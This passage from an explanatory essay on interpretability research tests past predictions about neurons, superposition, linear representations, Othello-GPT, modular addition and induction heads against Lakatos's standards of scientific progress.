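Zhiwei Ding, Andreas Tolias and colleagues came closest to a test in 2023, in *Bipartite Invariance in Mouse Primary Visual Cortex*. They recorded neurons in the first visual area of the cortex while mice looked at natural images, and trained a network to predict each neuron's response. They then used the network to design a varied set of images that should excite a given neuron, and showed these to the mice. Many neurons had a receptive field (the patch of the scene a neuron responds to) with two parts. One part responded best to a fixed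 pattern, and the other responded to a texture however it was shifted. In the natural images that excited these neurons most, the border between the two parts tended to line up with object boundaries where the fineness of detail changed.

This is a success for the 2020 suggestion. Ding's team were studying which image changes leave mouse neurons' responses unaffected, and had no stake in InceptionV1. They used an artificial network to design their images, but the check on living animals guards against mistaking the network's properties for the mouse's. The match is only partial, because the mouse neurons are defined by their tolerance of shifted textures, which the Circuits articles had not predicted. The general idea was also familiar to neuroscientists, who had known since the 1990s that some cells in the cat's visual cortex respond to edges marked by a change of contrast or texture instead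 of brightness, so someone who knew that work would have been less surprised than a machine-learning researcher.

### Labels that fool a classifier

The second candidate comes from a different network, CLIP, which OpenAI trained on captioned pictures and released in January 2021. Users can make their own classifier from it by describing what they want in ordinary language, as Dynamically Typed's *Three times Distill* explains. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, published in March 2021 by Gabriel Goh, Cammarata and colleagues, reported that some of CLIP's neurons respond to both a thing and its written name. One neuron fired for a photograph of someone dressed as Spider-Man, a drawing of the character and the word "spider".

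If the same neuron responds to a word and to the object it names, writing the word on a different object should make the model misclassify that object. Goh's team stuck a note with "iPod" handwritten on it to an apple, and CLIP gave "iPod" a probability of 99.7 per cent. They also found a neuron that responded to both piggy banks and dollar signs, and got the model to classify a poodle as a piggy bank by covering the picture with dollar signs.

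The attack was striking, but the prediction and the result appeared in the same article, so the record doesn't show which came first. Someone who knew nothing about single neurons could also have guessed that a label would influence CLIP's answers, because its makers had already reported that it could recognise text in images. The dollar signs are better evidence because the choice of symbol came from examining a particular neuron. The apple experiment does not show that CLIP mistook the fruit for a music player, since it had to pick from a fixed list with no option such as "an apple with a note on it".

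### The cat-and-car neuron

The thread reported that many neurons, unlike the curve detectors, responded to several unrelated things. Its best-known example was neuron 4e:55 in InceptionV1, which responded to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Nobody can read a circuit by labelling its neurons if a single neuron can respond to such different things.

In 2020, Olah and colleagues rejected the possibility that such a neuron responds to a single thing that people have failed to recognise. Feature visualisation had produced images of a cat's eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, which they took as evidence that the neuron responded to each of these separately. *Features*, an online introduction to the subject, adds that researchers had asked whether the neuron responded to an abstract quality such as sleekness or curvedness, but that snakes and ferrets did not activate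 it.

They also described a circuit in which InceptionV1 builds a clear car detector in one layer and then, in the next, seems to spread the car signal over several neurons that mostly detect dogs. They called this superposition, the idea that a network with too few neurons for its features stores unrelated ones in overlapping combinations of neurons. Superposition became the standard explanation of polysemantic neurons.

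A neuron can also respond to several things without superposition, and *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* gives three ways this can happen. In the simplest, a network has no more features than neurons and keeps the features from overlapping, but represents them along directions that do not line up with the neurons. Each neuron therefore responds a little to several features.

### Cammarata's re-reading

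In October 2026 Cammarata, by then at the interpretability company Goodfire, published *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay of about 26,000 words that rejects the explanation he had helped to establish. He argues that researchers misread the early evidence for superposition and that they can study a network's own neurons directly. He calls this view a working hypothesis.

His argument about the cat-and-car neuron depends on how feature visualisation can go wrong. *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*, an article on the Chinese technology site Leiphone, describes the new method. If a program only maximises a neuron's response, whiskers and fur appear in the result even if the neuron doesn't detect them, because InceptionV1's training images include many cats and dogs. Cammarata's team adjusted the program to stay close to the way real images excite the neuron. They also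 looked at what makes its response most negative. Their results suggest that neuron 4e:55 responds to V shapes, including a fox's pointed face, a burst of flame and the jets of water from a fireboat, and that round things, such as balls and wheels, lower its response.

The team re-examined the car-and-dog circuit by tracing signals through it and cutting connections. According to Leiphone, they concluded that the supposed dog neurons detect whether an object is symmetrical and facing the camera, as both cars and dogs often are. Cammarata adds that no later neuron reads out the combination in which the car was supposedly stored. He says this circuit was the only example the 2020 essay showed and the only one he ever saw, and that to his knowledge nobody has published a second.

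He then retrained InceptionV1 with improvements that became standard after 2014, keeping its size and training data the same. He finds 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons in the improved network's last layer easy to interpret, whereas he and his colleagues had found almost no readable ones in that layer of the original. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. He reports that the small ones had one neuron for cars in general where a large network had separate neurons for different kinds of car, and that they did not combine unrelated things in a single neuron.

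The most direct challenge to superposition was an experiment on layer 3b, which contains the curve detectors. The team cut the layer from 480 neurons to 10 and retrained the network from scratch. If networks pack unrelated features together when they run out of room, each of the ten neurons should have responded to a mix of unrelated features. According to Leiphone, all ten were readable but broader than before. One responded to curves and rings at angles that had previously been split among ten neurons.

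This is good evidence against a simple version of superposition, in which any shortage of neurons makes them respond to a mix of unrelated features. It is weaker evidence against the full theory, which predicts that networks pack together mainly rare features, because these seldom interfere with one another. Curves and circles appear in most photographs. A network with only ten neurons for early vision might well keep the most useful general patterns and lose the rest, which supporters of superposition could also have expected.

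The essay reports preliminary audits of a language model, Alibaba's open Qwen3-32B. Cammarata's team looked separately at each neuron's positive and negative responses, which he calls its poles. They estimate that about 90 per cent of poles have one main job and another 7 per cent have two related jobs, while 2 to 4 per cent remain unexplained. Cammarata warns that the 90 per cent figure depends on how weak a response one counts and what one regards as a single job. In 2023 a project he had started at OpenAI judged about 1.7 per cent of neurons interpretable, but that project studied a different model and used different standards, so the difference between the two figures is not a simple measure of progress.

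He proposes an alternative to superposition, which he calls recursive generalisation, in which a neuron starts by detecting one thing during training and then comes to detect others, each related to the one before. One neuron in a language model detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last would think the neuron detected two unrelated things.

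### Objections, and Transluce's earlier return to neurons

Some readers were delighted by the essay, but others thought it claimed too much. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an article in MIT Technology Review, reports several of their objections. Christopher Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch and said that it did not make the underlying problems any easier, though a year earlier, in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, he had written that the field's success stories were increasing fast. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit research group, wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01 per cent of how the best models work, and that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting, but it did not change his general view of the field.

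Hilton's 0.01 per cent and Cammarata's 90 per cent could both be right. A label such as "fires on stories about the Titanic" describes when a neuron responds, but not how thousands of neurons together produce an answer, which is most of what anyone would want to know about a powerful model. Cammarata replied that some people had taken his claims too far, and that it is still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter. Money is also at stake. According to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye*, OpenAI's chief executive took a particular interest in Cammarata's work during talks about buying or working with Goodfire.

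Transluce, a non-profit research laboratory, had gone back to neurons almost a year before Cammarata. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that explanations based on a language model's neurons are as compact as those based on sparse autoencoders, which take a lot of extra computation to train. About a hundred neurons were enough to control whether a model made a verb agree with its subject. The researchers also traced how a model gets from a city to the capital of its state, and could change its answer by adjusting a few neurons in the middle of the chain.

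By October 2026, it was no longer surprising that neurons could be useful. Arora and colleagues did not need to decide whether superposition exists, because a circuit made of neurons can work even if some of those neurons have other functions elsewhere. Cammarata added the claim that these other functions are nearly always related.

### Tests since October

Goodfire's technical paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, followed on 10 November. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), including Cammarata, studied a newer Qwen model that sends each piece of text to a few of its many sub-networks, called experts. They listed three ways neurons could have turned out to be hopeless units of study. Single neurons might rarely have an identifiable role, they might respond strongly to too wide a range of inputs, or they might not fit any description precise enough to predict when they fire.

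To test the first possibility, they switched off the weakest 92.2 per cent of neuron activations in the experts at each step. The model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next piece of text, rose by only 2.9 per cent. To test the second, they grouped each neuron's strong responses by the circuits involved and found that most neurons had one role, or one that mattered far more than the others. To test the third, they had AI agents write a short description of each neuron. Another model used the description to distinguish passages that activate the neuron from random text, with 95 per cent accuracy. Agents could also write passages that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion pieces of text.

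The comparison with random text is an easy test, since a rough idea of the topic is enough to pass it. The written passages are a harder test, because a wrong description would be unlikely to produce record responses. Neither test rules out a second function that the description omits, and Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

Researchers outside Goodfire soon checked the first result on other models. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, allowed the same 2.9 per cent rise in loss and measured how many neurons 23 open models needed to stay within it. In each of the four families of ordinary models, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number of them:

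| Family | Sizes compared (parameters) | Neurons needed per piece of text |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

A person could not read an explanation that involves 286,000 neurons for every word or so, even if each neuron had a perfect label. Goodfire's own model also looked less sparse when inneratom-ai counted one always-on expert that Goodfire had left out, which raised the share of neurons needed from 7.8 to 12 per cent. In two other mixture-of-experts models, much of the neurons' apparent selectivity came from how text was sorted before it reached them. These results concern sparsity and give little evidence about whether a neuron's jobs are related. The group has announced a labelling study to test the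 90 per cent claim directly.

Shone and Dunlap (2026) came closer to that question in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*. Working in a fellowship programme at the AI company Anthropic, they examined what a neuron adds to a model's output as well as what makes it fire. In about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. One neuron looks polysemantic because it fires for both the author of the fourth Gospel and John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, but in both cases it promotes the word "John".

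This supports Cammarata's suspicion that people have been looking for the shared property in the wrong place. But the result covers only what a neuron adds "at once", so a neuron that added one concept in one setting and an unrelated one in another would not count against it. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap report that neurons detect harmful text better than keyword search, though usually less well than classifiers trained for the purpose.

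Some evidence points the other way. For AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* finds that neurons give a less complete and less understandable account than principal components, the directions along which activations vary most. AlexNet is older than InceptionV1, so Cammarata could blame this result on its outdated design. testingthewaters (2026) raises a broader worry in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*. People want interpretability partly to predict what a model will do in untested situations, but the Goodfire results describe neurons only on the text that researchers used.

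### Explanation or hindsight?

As a claim about neuron 4e:55, the V shape is a reinterpretation after the fact. Researchers had known for years what excited the neuron, and Cammarata's team looked for a description to cover it. They had many to choose from, because cats, cars, foxes and flames share many properties. If V shapes had failed, they could have tried symmetry or shininess. People are also good at finding themes. In *Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks* (2013), Christian Szegedy and colleagues found that random combinations of neurons looked just as meaningful as single neurons, judging by the images that excited each most strongly.

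Recursive generalisation allows even more freedom. Leiphone gives the example of a neuron whose responses start with rapeseed flowers, spread to yellow things and round things, then to dogs in flower fields, and finally to broccoli. A chain like that can connect almost any two things. If any such chain counts as an explanation, the theory cannot fail, and by Lakatos's standard it adds nothing.

But Cammarata's claim about growth does rule out some results. If "do it yourself" grew out of "iy" by way of "diy", the neuron must have responded first to "iy", then to "diy", and then to "do it yourself" during training. Researchers could write down the chain from the finished network and then check it against saved copies from earlier in training. Cammarata reports that neurons grow this way everywhere he has looked, but without a chain written down in advance, it is hard to judge how strongly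 this supports his claim. The results from the retrained networks also add content, because superposition gave people a reason to expect something different. Overall, the explanation is new and testable, but most of the evidence so far comes from its author's company, and the famous example it is attached to does little to support it.

The five questions give different answers for the two earlier predictions and for the essay:

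| | High-low frequency detectors in animals | Written labels | Cammarata's essay |
|---|---|---|---|
| What did researchers predict, and when? | A possible match in animals, in March 2020, three years before the mouse study | That a label would fool CLIP, published with the result | That crowded networks merge related things, published with the results |
| Did others expect otherwise? | Partly, though similar cells were known in cats | Hardly, since CLIP could read | Yes, most of the field accepted superposition |
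| What did they find? | Mouse neurons that match in part | Labels and symbols changed the answer | Mostly readable neurons, by Goodfire's own judgement |
| What did they then change? | Nothing | Nothing | The inner belt, by dropping superposition and returning to neurons |
| Did the change predict something new, and has anyone confirmed it? | No change to test | No change to test | Yes, with some support for language models and no outside test of the V shape |

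### An experiment that would decide

Drawings settled most of the argument about curve detectors, and they could do the same for neuron 4e:55. Someone would record the V-shape hypothesis in advance and then make two sets of pictures. The first would show cat faces and car fronts with round outlines, though the cats would keep their eyes, whiskers and fur. The second would show only V shapes, in many sizes, colours and textures. If Cammarata is right, the second set should excite the neuron much more than the first. If the neuron responds to cats and cars as two separate features, the round cats should still excite it and the V shapes should have little effect.

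That would settle the question for only one neuron. The 99 per cent figure needs a control more like LIGO's secret injections. An organiser could make fake neurons by adding together the activations of two real ones with clearly unrelated jobs, such as detecting clocks and detecting grass, and mix them in with the real neurons. The people or AI agents writing the descriptions would not know which were which. If they found one main job for most of the fakes, their verdict on the real neurons would be worthless. If they rejected nearly all the fakes and still found one job for 99 per cent of the real neurons, it would be very hard to defend superposition as an account of that layer.

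## Predictions tested in small transformers: Othello, modular addition and induction heads

Small networks trained on games or arithmetic are easier to check than image classifiers, because researchers know the rules and can compute the right answer at every step, whereas nobody can look up what a neuron in an image classifier should detect. Most of these small networks are transformers, the design behind today's language models. A transformer receives a sequence of tokens, which may be moves, numbers or pieces of words, and turns each one into a list of activations. In every layer, components called attention heads copy information from earlier tokens to later ones, and ordinary neurons then process each token separately.

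### Reading the board from Othello-GPT

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. Each new disc flips any enemy discs caught in a straight line between it and another disc of its own colour, so one move can change distant squares. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer called Othello-GPT to predict the next legal move from the moves so far. It learned from 20 million games of random legal play and received no information about the board or the rules.

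The Othello network's top-ranked move was illegal in 0.01 per cent of cases after training, compared with 93 per cent before. It had not simply memorised games. When Li and colleagues left out every game that began with one particular opening move, out of the four possible, a network trained on the rest still had an error rate of only 0.02 per cent.

They then trained probes to read from the activations whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes, which can only compute weighted sums of the activations, got at least 20 per cent of the squares wrong in every layer, not much better than the 27 per cent or so they got wrong on a network with random weights. Probes with a hidden layer got as few as 1.7 per cent wrong on the trained network, but about 25 per cent wrong on the random one. So the hidden layer could not work out the board by itself, and the low error rate depended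 on what the network had learned in training.

To test whether the network uses this information, Li and colleagues adjusted its activations until the probe classified one disc as the opposite colour. They then compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The network made an average of 0.12 errors per position, counting both illegal moves it predicted and legal moves it missed, compared with 2.68 without the adjustment. The method worked just as well on boards that no legal game could produce.

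Li and colleagues concluded that the representation was "nonlinear in an essential way". This counted against the linear representation hypothesis (that features are directions), which most research on features and circuits relies on.

### Mine and yours

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, studied the same network but trained probes to tell whether a disc belonged to the player about to move, rather than whether it was black or white. These linear probes got up to 99.6 per cent of squares right, while linear probes for black and white never exceeded 75 per cent in their tests. They could also flip a disc in the network's representation of the board by adding one direction to the activations in each layer. After this edit the network made 0.10 mistakes per position, compared with 0.12 using the earlier,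 more elaborate method and 2.72 with no edit.

A little algebra shows why the labels matter so much. Suppose the network has a direction for ownership, *m*, which is +1 for the current player's discs and −1 for the opponent's. Suppose it has another for the turn, *t*, which is +1 when black is to move and −1 when white is. A disc is then black when *m* × *t* = +1. A linear probe can calculate only a weighted sum:

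score = *um* + *vt* + *c*

The scores of the two black cases, *m* = *t* = 1 and *m* = *t* = −1, add up to 2*c*, and so do the scores of the two white cases. So no choice of weights can give both black cases higher scores than both white ones. A probe with a hidden layer can in effect multiply *m* by *t*, and Nanda suspects that the earlier probes did this.

### What was on record beforehand

In *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, the blog post that announced the result, Nanda says his best guess had been that the network had a linear code for simpler features, from which the probe computed the board. But he took the success of Li and colleagues' edits as moderate evidence against this guess, and a truly nonlinear code would have made him notably more pessimistic about the whole field. He had also heard that Chris Olah, in a discussion with Martin Wattenberg,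 had put on record that the probe was computing the board from an underlying linear representation, while Wattenberg, who co-wrote the first paper and later the second, thought the representation was nonlinear.

This is unusually good evidence of a risky prediction, though it is second-hand and appeared only after the result. It also covers only the general claim, as nobody had predicted "mine and yours". Nanda came across that while looking at single neurons, some of which fired on every other move. One responded to a white disc on D1 with a black disc on E2 on odd-numbered moves, and to the reverse on even-numbered moves. Olah's prediction was much less specific than Le Verrier's prediction of Neptune, which gave Galle a position to search.

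Nanda probably could not have found a linear code this accurate just by trying enough labels. The new labels differ from the old ones only by whose turn it is, and the same rule had to work for all 64 squares in a thousand games that the probes had not seen. A success was therefore unlikely unless the network used a code of this kind. A failure would have been less informative, because people who believed in a linear code could have kept looking for better labels.

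The revision changed an assumption in the outer belt and kept the claim about directions. This followed the programme's usual advice to look for a simpler feature when a direction seems to be missing. The revision also led Nanda and colleagues to find attention heads that copied information only from the current player's moves, or only from the opponent's, and a direction for discs that had just been flipped. Subtracting that direction changed the predicted moves as expected. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) separately reported a linear representation of the board that affected the next move. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) built on the linear representation to explain what individual neurons do. By Lakatos's test the revision is progressive, and it is the clearest such case in interpretability so far.

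### Two harder tests

The second paper's random-weights control was weak. Its probes got only about 35 per cent of squares right on a random network, although anyone who always answered "empty" would be right about half the time. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, used a stricter baseline, which records who placed a disc on each square but never works out any flips. That alone gives the right colour for 80 per cent of squares. Garg then measured how much of the remaining gap a probe closes:

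share of the gap = (probe's accuracy − baseline) ÷ (1 − baseline)

The linear probe for black and white scored 74 per cent, below the baseline, so it gave no evidence of anything beyond who had played where. The linear probe for "mine" and "yours" scored 99 per cent against a baseline of 81, closing 92 per cent of the gap to perfect accuracy. The 2023 result therefore holds under a control that the original study did not use.

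Nanda and colleagues ran the other test themselves. If the network computes legal moves from its representation of the board, that representation should be correct in an earlier layer than the moves. But from about the middle of the game, the moves were often correct first. They suggest that simpler rules may be enough once most squares are full, because a growing share of the empty squares are then legal moves. Editing the board representation still changed the predictions late in the game, so the network seems to have more than one way of finding a legal move.

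### Days in a circle and counts on a curve

Directions are well suited to representing an Othello square, which has only three possible states, but they may be less suited to representing other things. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) disputed one of the two claims they identified in the linear representation hypothesis, that every feature lies along a single line. They did not dispute the other claim, that a model's activations are sums of a few such features.

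Engels and colleagues call a feature truly multidimensional if it cannot be divided into parts that vary independently or into parts that never occur together. A location can be divided into latitude and longitude, which may vary independently, and a dog's breed can be divided into separate breeds, which seldom occur in the same dog. A point on a circle cannot be divided in either way, because its horizontal position restricts its vertical position without fixing it. Using sparse autoencoders, they found that the language model GPT-2 arranges the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century in circles.

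Engels and colleagues then tested two larger models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, on questions such as what day comes two days after Monday. Moving the activations to another point on the circle changed the answer almost as much as replacing all the activations in that layer. But having a circle is not enough to do the sum, since GPT-2 has one for weekdays and got only 8 of the 49 weekday questions right. The search also found few other interpretable multidimensional features, and they could not explain why there were so few.

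A stranger example is how a model breaks lines in text of fixed width. To do this well, it has to track how many characters are already on the line. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, fitted a linear probe to the activations of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, and it accounted for 98.5 per cent of the variation in the count. The average activations for counts from 1 to 150 form a twisting curve, not the straight line one would infer from the probe, and it takes six dimensions to capture 95 per cent of their variation. When the researchers replaced the activations in those six dimensions with those for another count, the model broke the line in a different place.

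A linear probe can succeed on a curved representation, because a curve can move steadily in one direction while winding through several others. Othello-GPT shows that a linear probe can also fail on a linear representation if the probe's labels don't match the variable the model encodes.

### How much "linear" still excludes

In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Olah responded to the circles. He wrote that his group's earlier definition had conflated two ideas. He kept the word "linear" for features that combine by addition and grow stronger by scaling up, and dropped the requirement that they be one-dimensional. Engels and colleagues accepted this usage and added "one-dimensionally" to their paper's title, which had said only that not all features are linear. In defence of changing definitions, Olah recommended *Proofs and Refutations*, Lakatos's book about how mathematicians improve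 their concepts when they meet counterexamples. Lakatos also mocks people in that book who redefine a term only to exclude a counterexample.

Which of these was Olah doing? It depends on how much the new definition rules out, and people use the word in several ways. The talk *What (and Why) is a Linear Representation?* counts at least three in the literature. Three versions of the hypothesis carry very different risks:

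| Claim | What would count against it | State of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Every feature is one direction | A feature that needs several dimensions | Circles and curves count against it |
| Features add together, and a feature's strength is its length | A code in which length changes the meaning | A counterexample in small recurrent networks |
| Features lie in some low-dimensional region | Very little, unless someone names the number of dimensions first | Hard to test |

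The counterexample comes from Róbert Csordás and colleagues, who reported in 2024 that small recurrent networks, an older design that reads one token at a time, can store a token's position in a sequence using the size of the network's activations instead of their direction. So the second claim can fail, and Olah said that researchers would have to start again if it failed in general. The third claim is nearly trivial for the weekdays, because any seven points fit into six dimensions, but finding 150 character counts in six dimensions is much more informative.

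Olah also wrote that if the model represented "midnight on Tuesday" between Tuesday and Wednesday, that would be some evidence that the days form one continuous feature. Engels and colleagues had already found that "very late on Monday" lies slightly closer to Tuesday. In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) examined Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta with 8 billion parameters. Adding a clock time moved a day's representation by at most 6 degrees, although neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart, and phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", moved it about as far. Pushing the activations halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours, while a push of the same size in a direction off the ring changed it by one to two hours.

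In that model the weekdays seem to be seven separate points that happen to form a circle. Gupta and colleagues point out that weekdays are discrete anyway, so a continuous quantity such as colour may behave differently. Another of their findings fits Olah's definition better. When a sentence left it unclear which of two days was meant, the activations moved about a quarter of the way towards the centre along one day's spoke, rather than round the circle. They should move this way if length measures strength.

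The redefinition was therefore only partly a rescue. It dropped a bold claim that had failed and kept a weaker one that can still be wrong, and one of the consequences people drew from it has failed for the best-known example. Lakatos would also have wanted somebody to predict a new kind of feature from the revised hypothesis and then find it.

### Adding by rotation

Researchers had earlier found circles in small networks that do modular addition, where numbers wrap round as hours do on a clock. In arithmetic modulo 7, for example, 5 + 4 = 2. A network can do such a sum by placing the numbers on a circle, about 51.4 degrees (360 ÷ 7) apart.

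1. The number 5 is at 257.1 degrees and 4 is at 205.7 degrees.
2. The two angles add up to 462.9 degrees, which is one full turn and 102.9 degrees.
3. The number at 102.9 degrees is 2.

The network has no angles to add, only the coordinates of the points, which are the cosine and sine of each angle. But school trigonometry gives the coordinates of the sum. The cosine is

cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B

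For 5 and 4 this is (−0.223 × −0.901) − (−0.975 × −0.434) = −0.223, the cosine of 102.9 degrees. A similar formula gives the sine. The network then scores each possible answer by how close it is to this point. The right answer scores 1 and its neighbours about 0.62.

With more numbers, the points on the circle are closer together. Modulo 113, a neighbour of the right answer would score 0.998, almost the same as the right answer. Using several circles, with the numbers going round each at a different speed, solves this problem because a wrong answer may come close on one circle but not on all of them.

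Nanda, Lawrence Chan and three co-authors found this method in a small transformer and described it in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023). They trained the network on 30 per cent of all sums modulo 113. It soon got those right but got the others wrong until much later, when it fairly suddenly got them right too. Researchers call this delayed success grokking, and it looked as if the network had found the solution by chance.

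The explanation suggested instead that if the rotation method grows gradually behind the memorised answers, traces of it should appear well before the jump. The team took the speeds that the finished network used and went back to saved copies from earlier in training. They measured how well each copy did with only those speeds left in, and how badly it did on its training sums with them removed. Both measures changed steadily long before the jump. This was a retrospective check rather than a forecast, because the speeds came from the end of the same run. But the formula left little room for adjustment, and the network's accuracy on new sums had not shown this growth.

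### Two algorithms for one sum

Work on the same task soon raised a problem for universality, the claim by Olah and colleagues that similar circuits form in different networks. In *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), Ziqian Zhong, Ziming Liu, Max Tegmark and Jacob Andreas called the rotation method the clock and reported a second method, the pizza, in similar networks.

A pizza network takes the point halfway between the two numbers instead of multiplying coordinates. For 5 and 4 modulo 7, this point lies at 231.4 degrees, and doubling that angle gives 462.9 degrees, the same as before. But when two numbers are on nearly opposite sides of the circle, their halfway point lies close to the centre, where its direction is hard to read. The network makes up for this weakness with other circles on which those pairs are closer together. The clock doesn't have this weakness, so researchers can tell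 the two methods apart by checking whether the strength of the answer depends on the difference between the numbers.

Networks with ordinary attention tended to learn the clock algorithm, while those whose attention weighted all tokens equally tended to learn the pizza algorithm. Some used both. A modest design change was enough to change the algorithm, even though every network first represented the numbers as points on circles.

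Other results have been just as mixed. Bilal Chughtai, Chan and Nanda studied networks trained on a wider class of such operations in *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023). All the networks learned circuits from one family, but which circuits a given network learned, and in what order, was arbitrary. In 2025 Gavin McCracken and colleagues argued that the clock and pizza algorithms are versions of one more abstract algorithm that all these networks use. They may be right, but almost any two correct methods share something at a high enough level of abstraction. Their argument supports universality only to the extent that it rules out methods a network might otherwise have used.

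Evidence from language models is also mixed. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024), Wes Gurnee and colleagues compared copies of GPT-2 trained from different random starting points and found that only 1 to 5 per cent of neurons had a close counterpart in the other copies. Yet *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) reports a corkscrew-shaped curve for character counts in Llama-3.1-8B, much like the one in Claude, which a different company trained. The shape of a representation may be more universal than the neurons that carry it, but that would be a narrower claim than the one from 2020.

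### Induction heads

An induction head is a mechanism for continuing a pattern that has occurred before. If a text mentions "Harriet Vane" and later says "Harriet", the head makes "Vane" more likely. It takes two attention heads in different layers:

1. A head in an early layer marks each token with the identity of the token before it, so "Vane" carries the mark "after Harriet".
2. When "Harriet" comes up again, the induction head searches for a token with that mark, finds "Vane" and copies it.

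In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022), Catherine Olsson, Nelson Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic made the much larger claim that induction heads might account for most in-context learning in transformers of any size. In-context learning is a model's ability to use earlier parts of a text to better predict later ones, for instance by picking up a task from a few examples. They measured it by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th.

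Part of their evidence was a proper test. Induction heads need two layers, so a one-layer transformer should not be able to form them, and one-layer models did lack the sudden improvement in in-context learning that larger models show early in training. The team then altered the design so that each token automatically carried some information about the one before it. A single layer should then be enough, and the altered one-layer model did show the improvement. Removing the heads from small models also damaged in-context learning. For large models, the team acknowledged that they had only a correlation, because the heads appeared at the same stage of training as the improvement.

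In 2024 Joy Crosbie and Ekaterina Shutova tested the claim in two larger models, with 8 billion and 20 billion parameters, by removing a small share of the strongest induction heads. Performance on abstract pattern tasks fell by up to about a third, close to the level of random guessing.

Those tasks suit a copying mechanism. Copying is not enough to give the opposite of a word after seeing a few examples, because the answer may not appear in the text. Researchers had meanwhile found attention heads whose output seems to represent the task itself. Adding that output, called a function vector, to an unrelated prompt can make a model give the opposite of a word without any examples.

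Kayo Yin and Jacob Steinhardt compared induction heads with function-vector heads across 12 language models in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025). Learning from a few examples depended mainly on the function-vector heads, especially in the larger models. After they accounted for heads that do both jobs, removing induction heads made little difference. This counts against the 2022 claim as most people understood it, but less against the claim as originally measured, because predicting the 500th token of an ordinary text often involves repeating names and phrases.

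Yin and Steinhardt also found that many function-vector heads start out as induction heads during training and change later. They suggest that the simpler induction mechanism may help the function-vector mechanism form. This suggestion adds new content that researchers could test, for example by preventing induction heads from forming and checking whether function-vector heads still appear.

### Several circuits for one behaviour

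Researchers who say they have found the circuit for a behaviour usually mean that a certain set of components reproduces it and that removing them destroys it. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), Maxime Méloux and three colleagues asked whether such tests pick out a single explanation. They trained networks on simple logical functions, such as "one or the other but not both", and kept the networks small enough to search every possible explanation.

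Researchers found dozens of different circuits that each reproduced a network's behaviour perfectly. What the parts of a single circuit compute could also be interpreted in many ways, some of which described incompatible algorithms. Each would have passed the usual tests. A researcher who stops at the first circuit that works may therefore have found one of many, so finding it is weaker evidence for that circuit than it appears.

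This undermines some results more than others. The clock and the pizza also give the same answers, but Zhong's team could tell them apart because they score the correct answer differently when the two numbers being added are far apart. Rival circuits are a serious problem only if nobody can find an input, or an edit to the network, that makes them behave differently. Méloux's networks may also have been unusually easy to explain in many ways, because the functions they learned have only a few possible inputs. A task with more possible inputs would rule out more candidate explanations, though nobody could then check them all.

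### The five questions

| | Othello | "Linear" after the circles | Modular addition | Induction heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What did researchers predict, and when? | Some linear code, reportedly on record before the result | That strength is length, in July 2024 | Gradual growth before the jump, published with the result | That they explain most in-context learning, in 2022 |
| Did others expect otherwise? | Yes, including an author of the first paper | Partly | Partly, since the jump looked sudden | Yes, some expected a more abstract kind of learning |
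| What did they find? | Probes 99.6 per cent accurate, and edits that worked | Uncertain weekdays shrink, but nothing lies between the days | Gradual growth, then a second algorithm | Strong effects on copying, weak ones on tasks learned from examples |
| What did they then change? | The labels, in the outer belt | The meaning of "linear", in the inner belt | Universality, loosened to families of circuits | The role of the heads, from the main mechanism to a possible first stage |
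| Did the change predict something new, and has anyone confirmed it? | Yes, in later work on heads and neurons | A little, and one consequence failed | Not clearly | Not yet tested |

### From small models to large ones

Othello-GPT has 25.3 million parameters, according to *From States to Dynamics* (2026). Llama-3.1-8B has more than 300 times as many, and it learned from ordinary text, where there is seldom a single right answer to compare with. Nanda warned at the time that extending the Othello result to language models was speculative.

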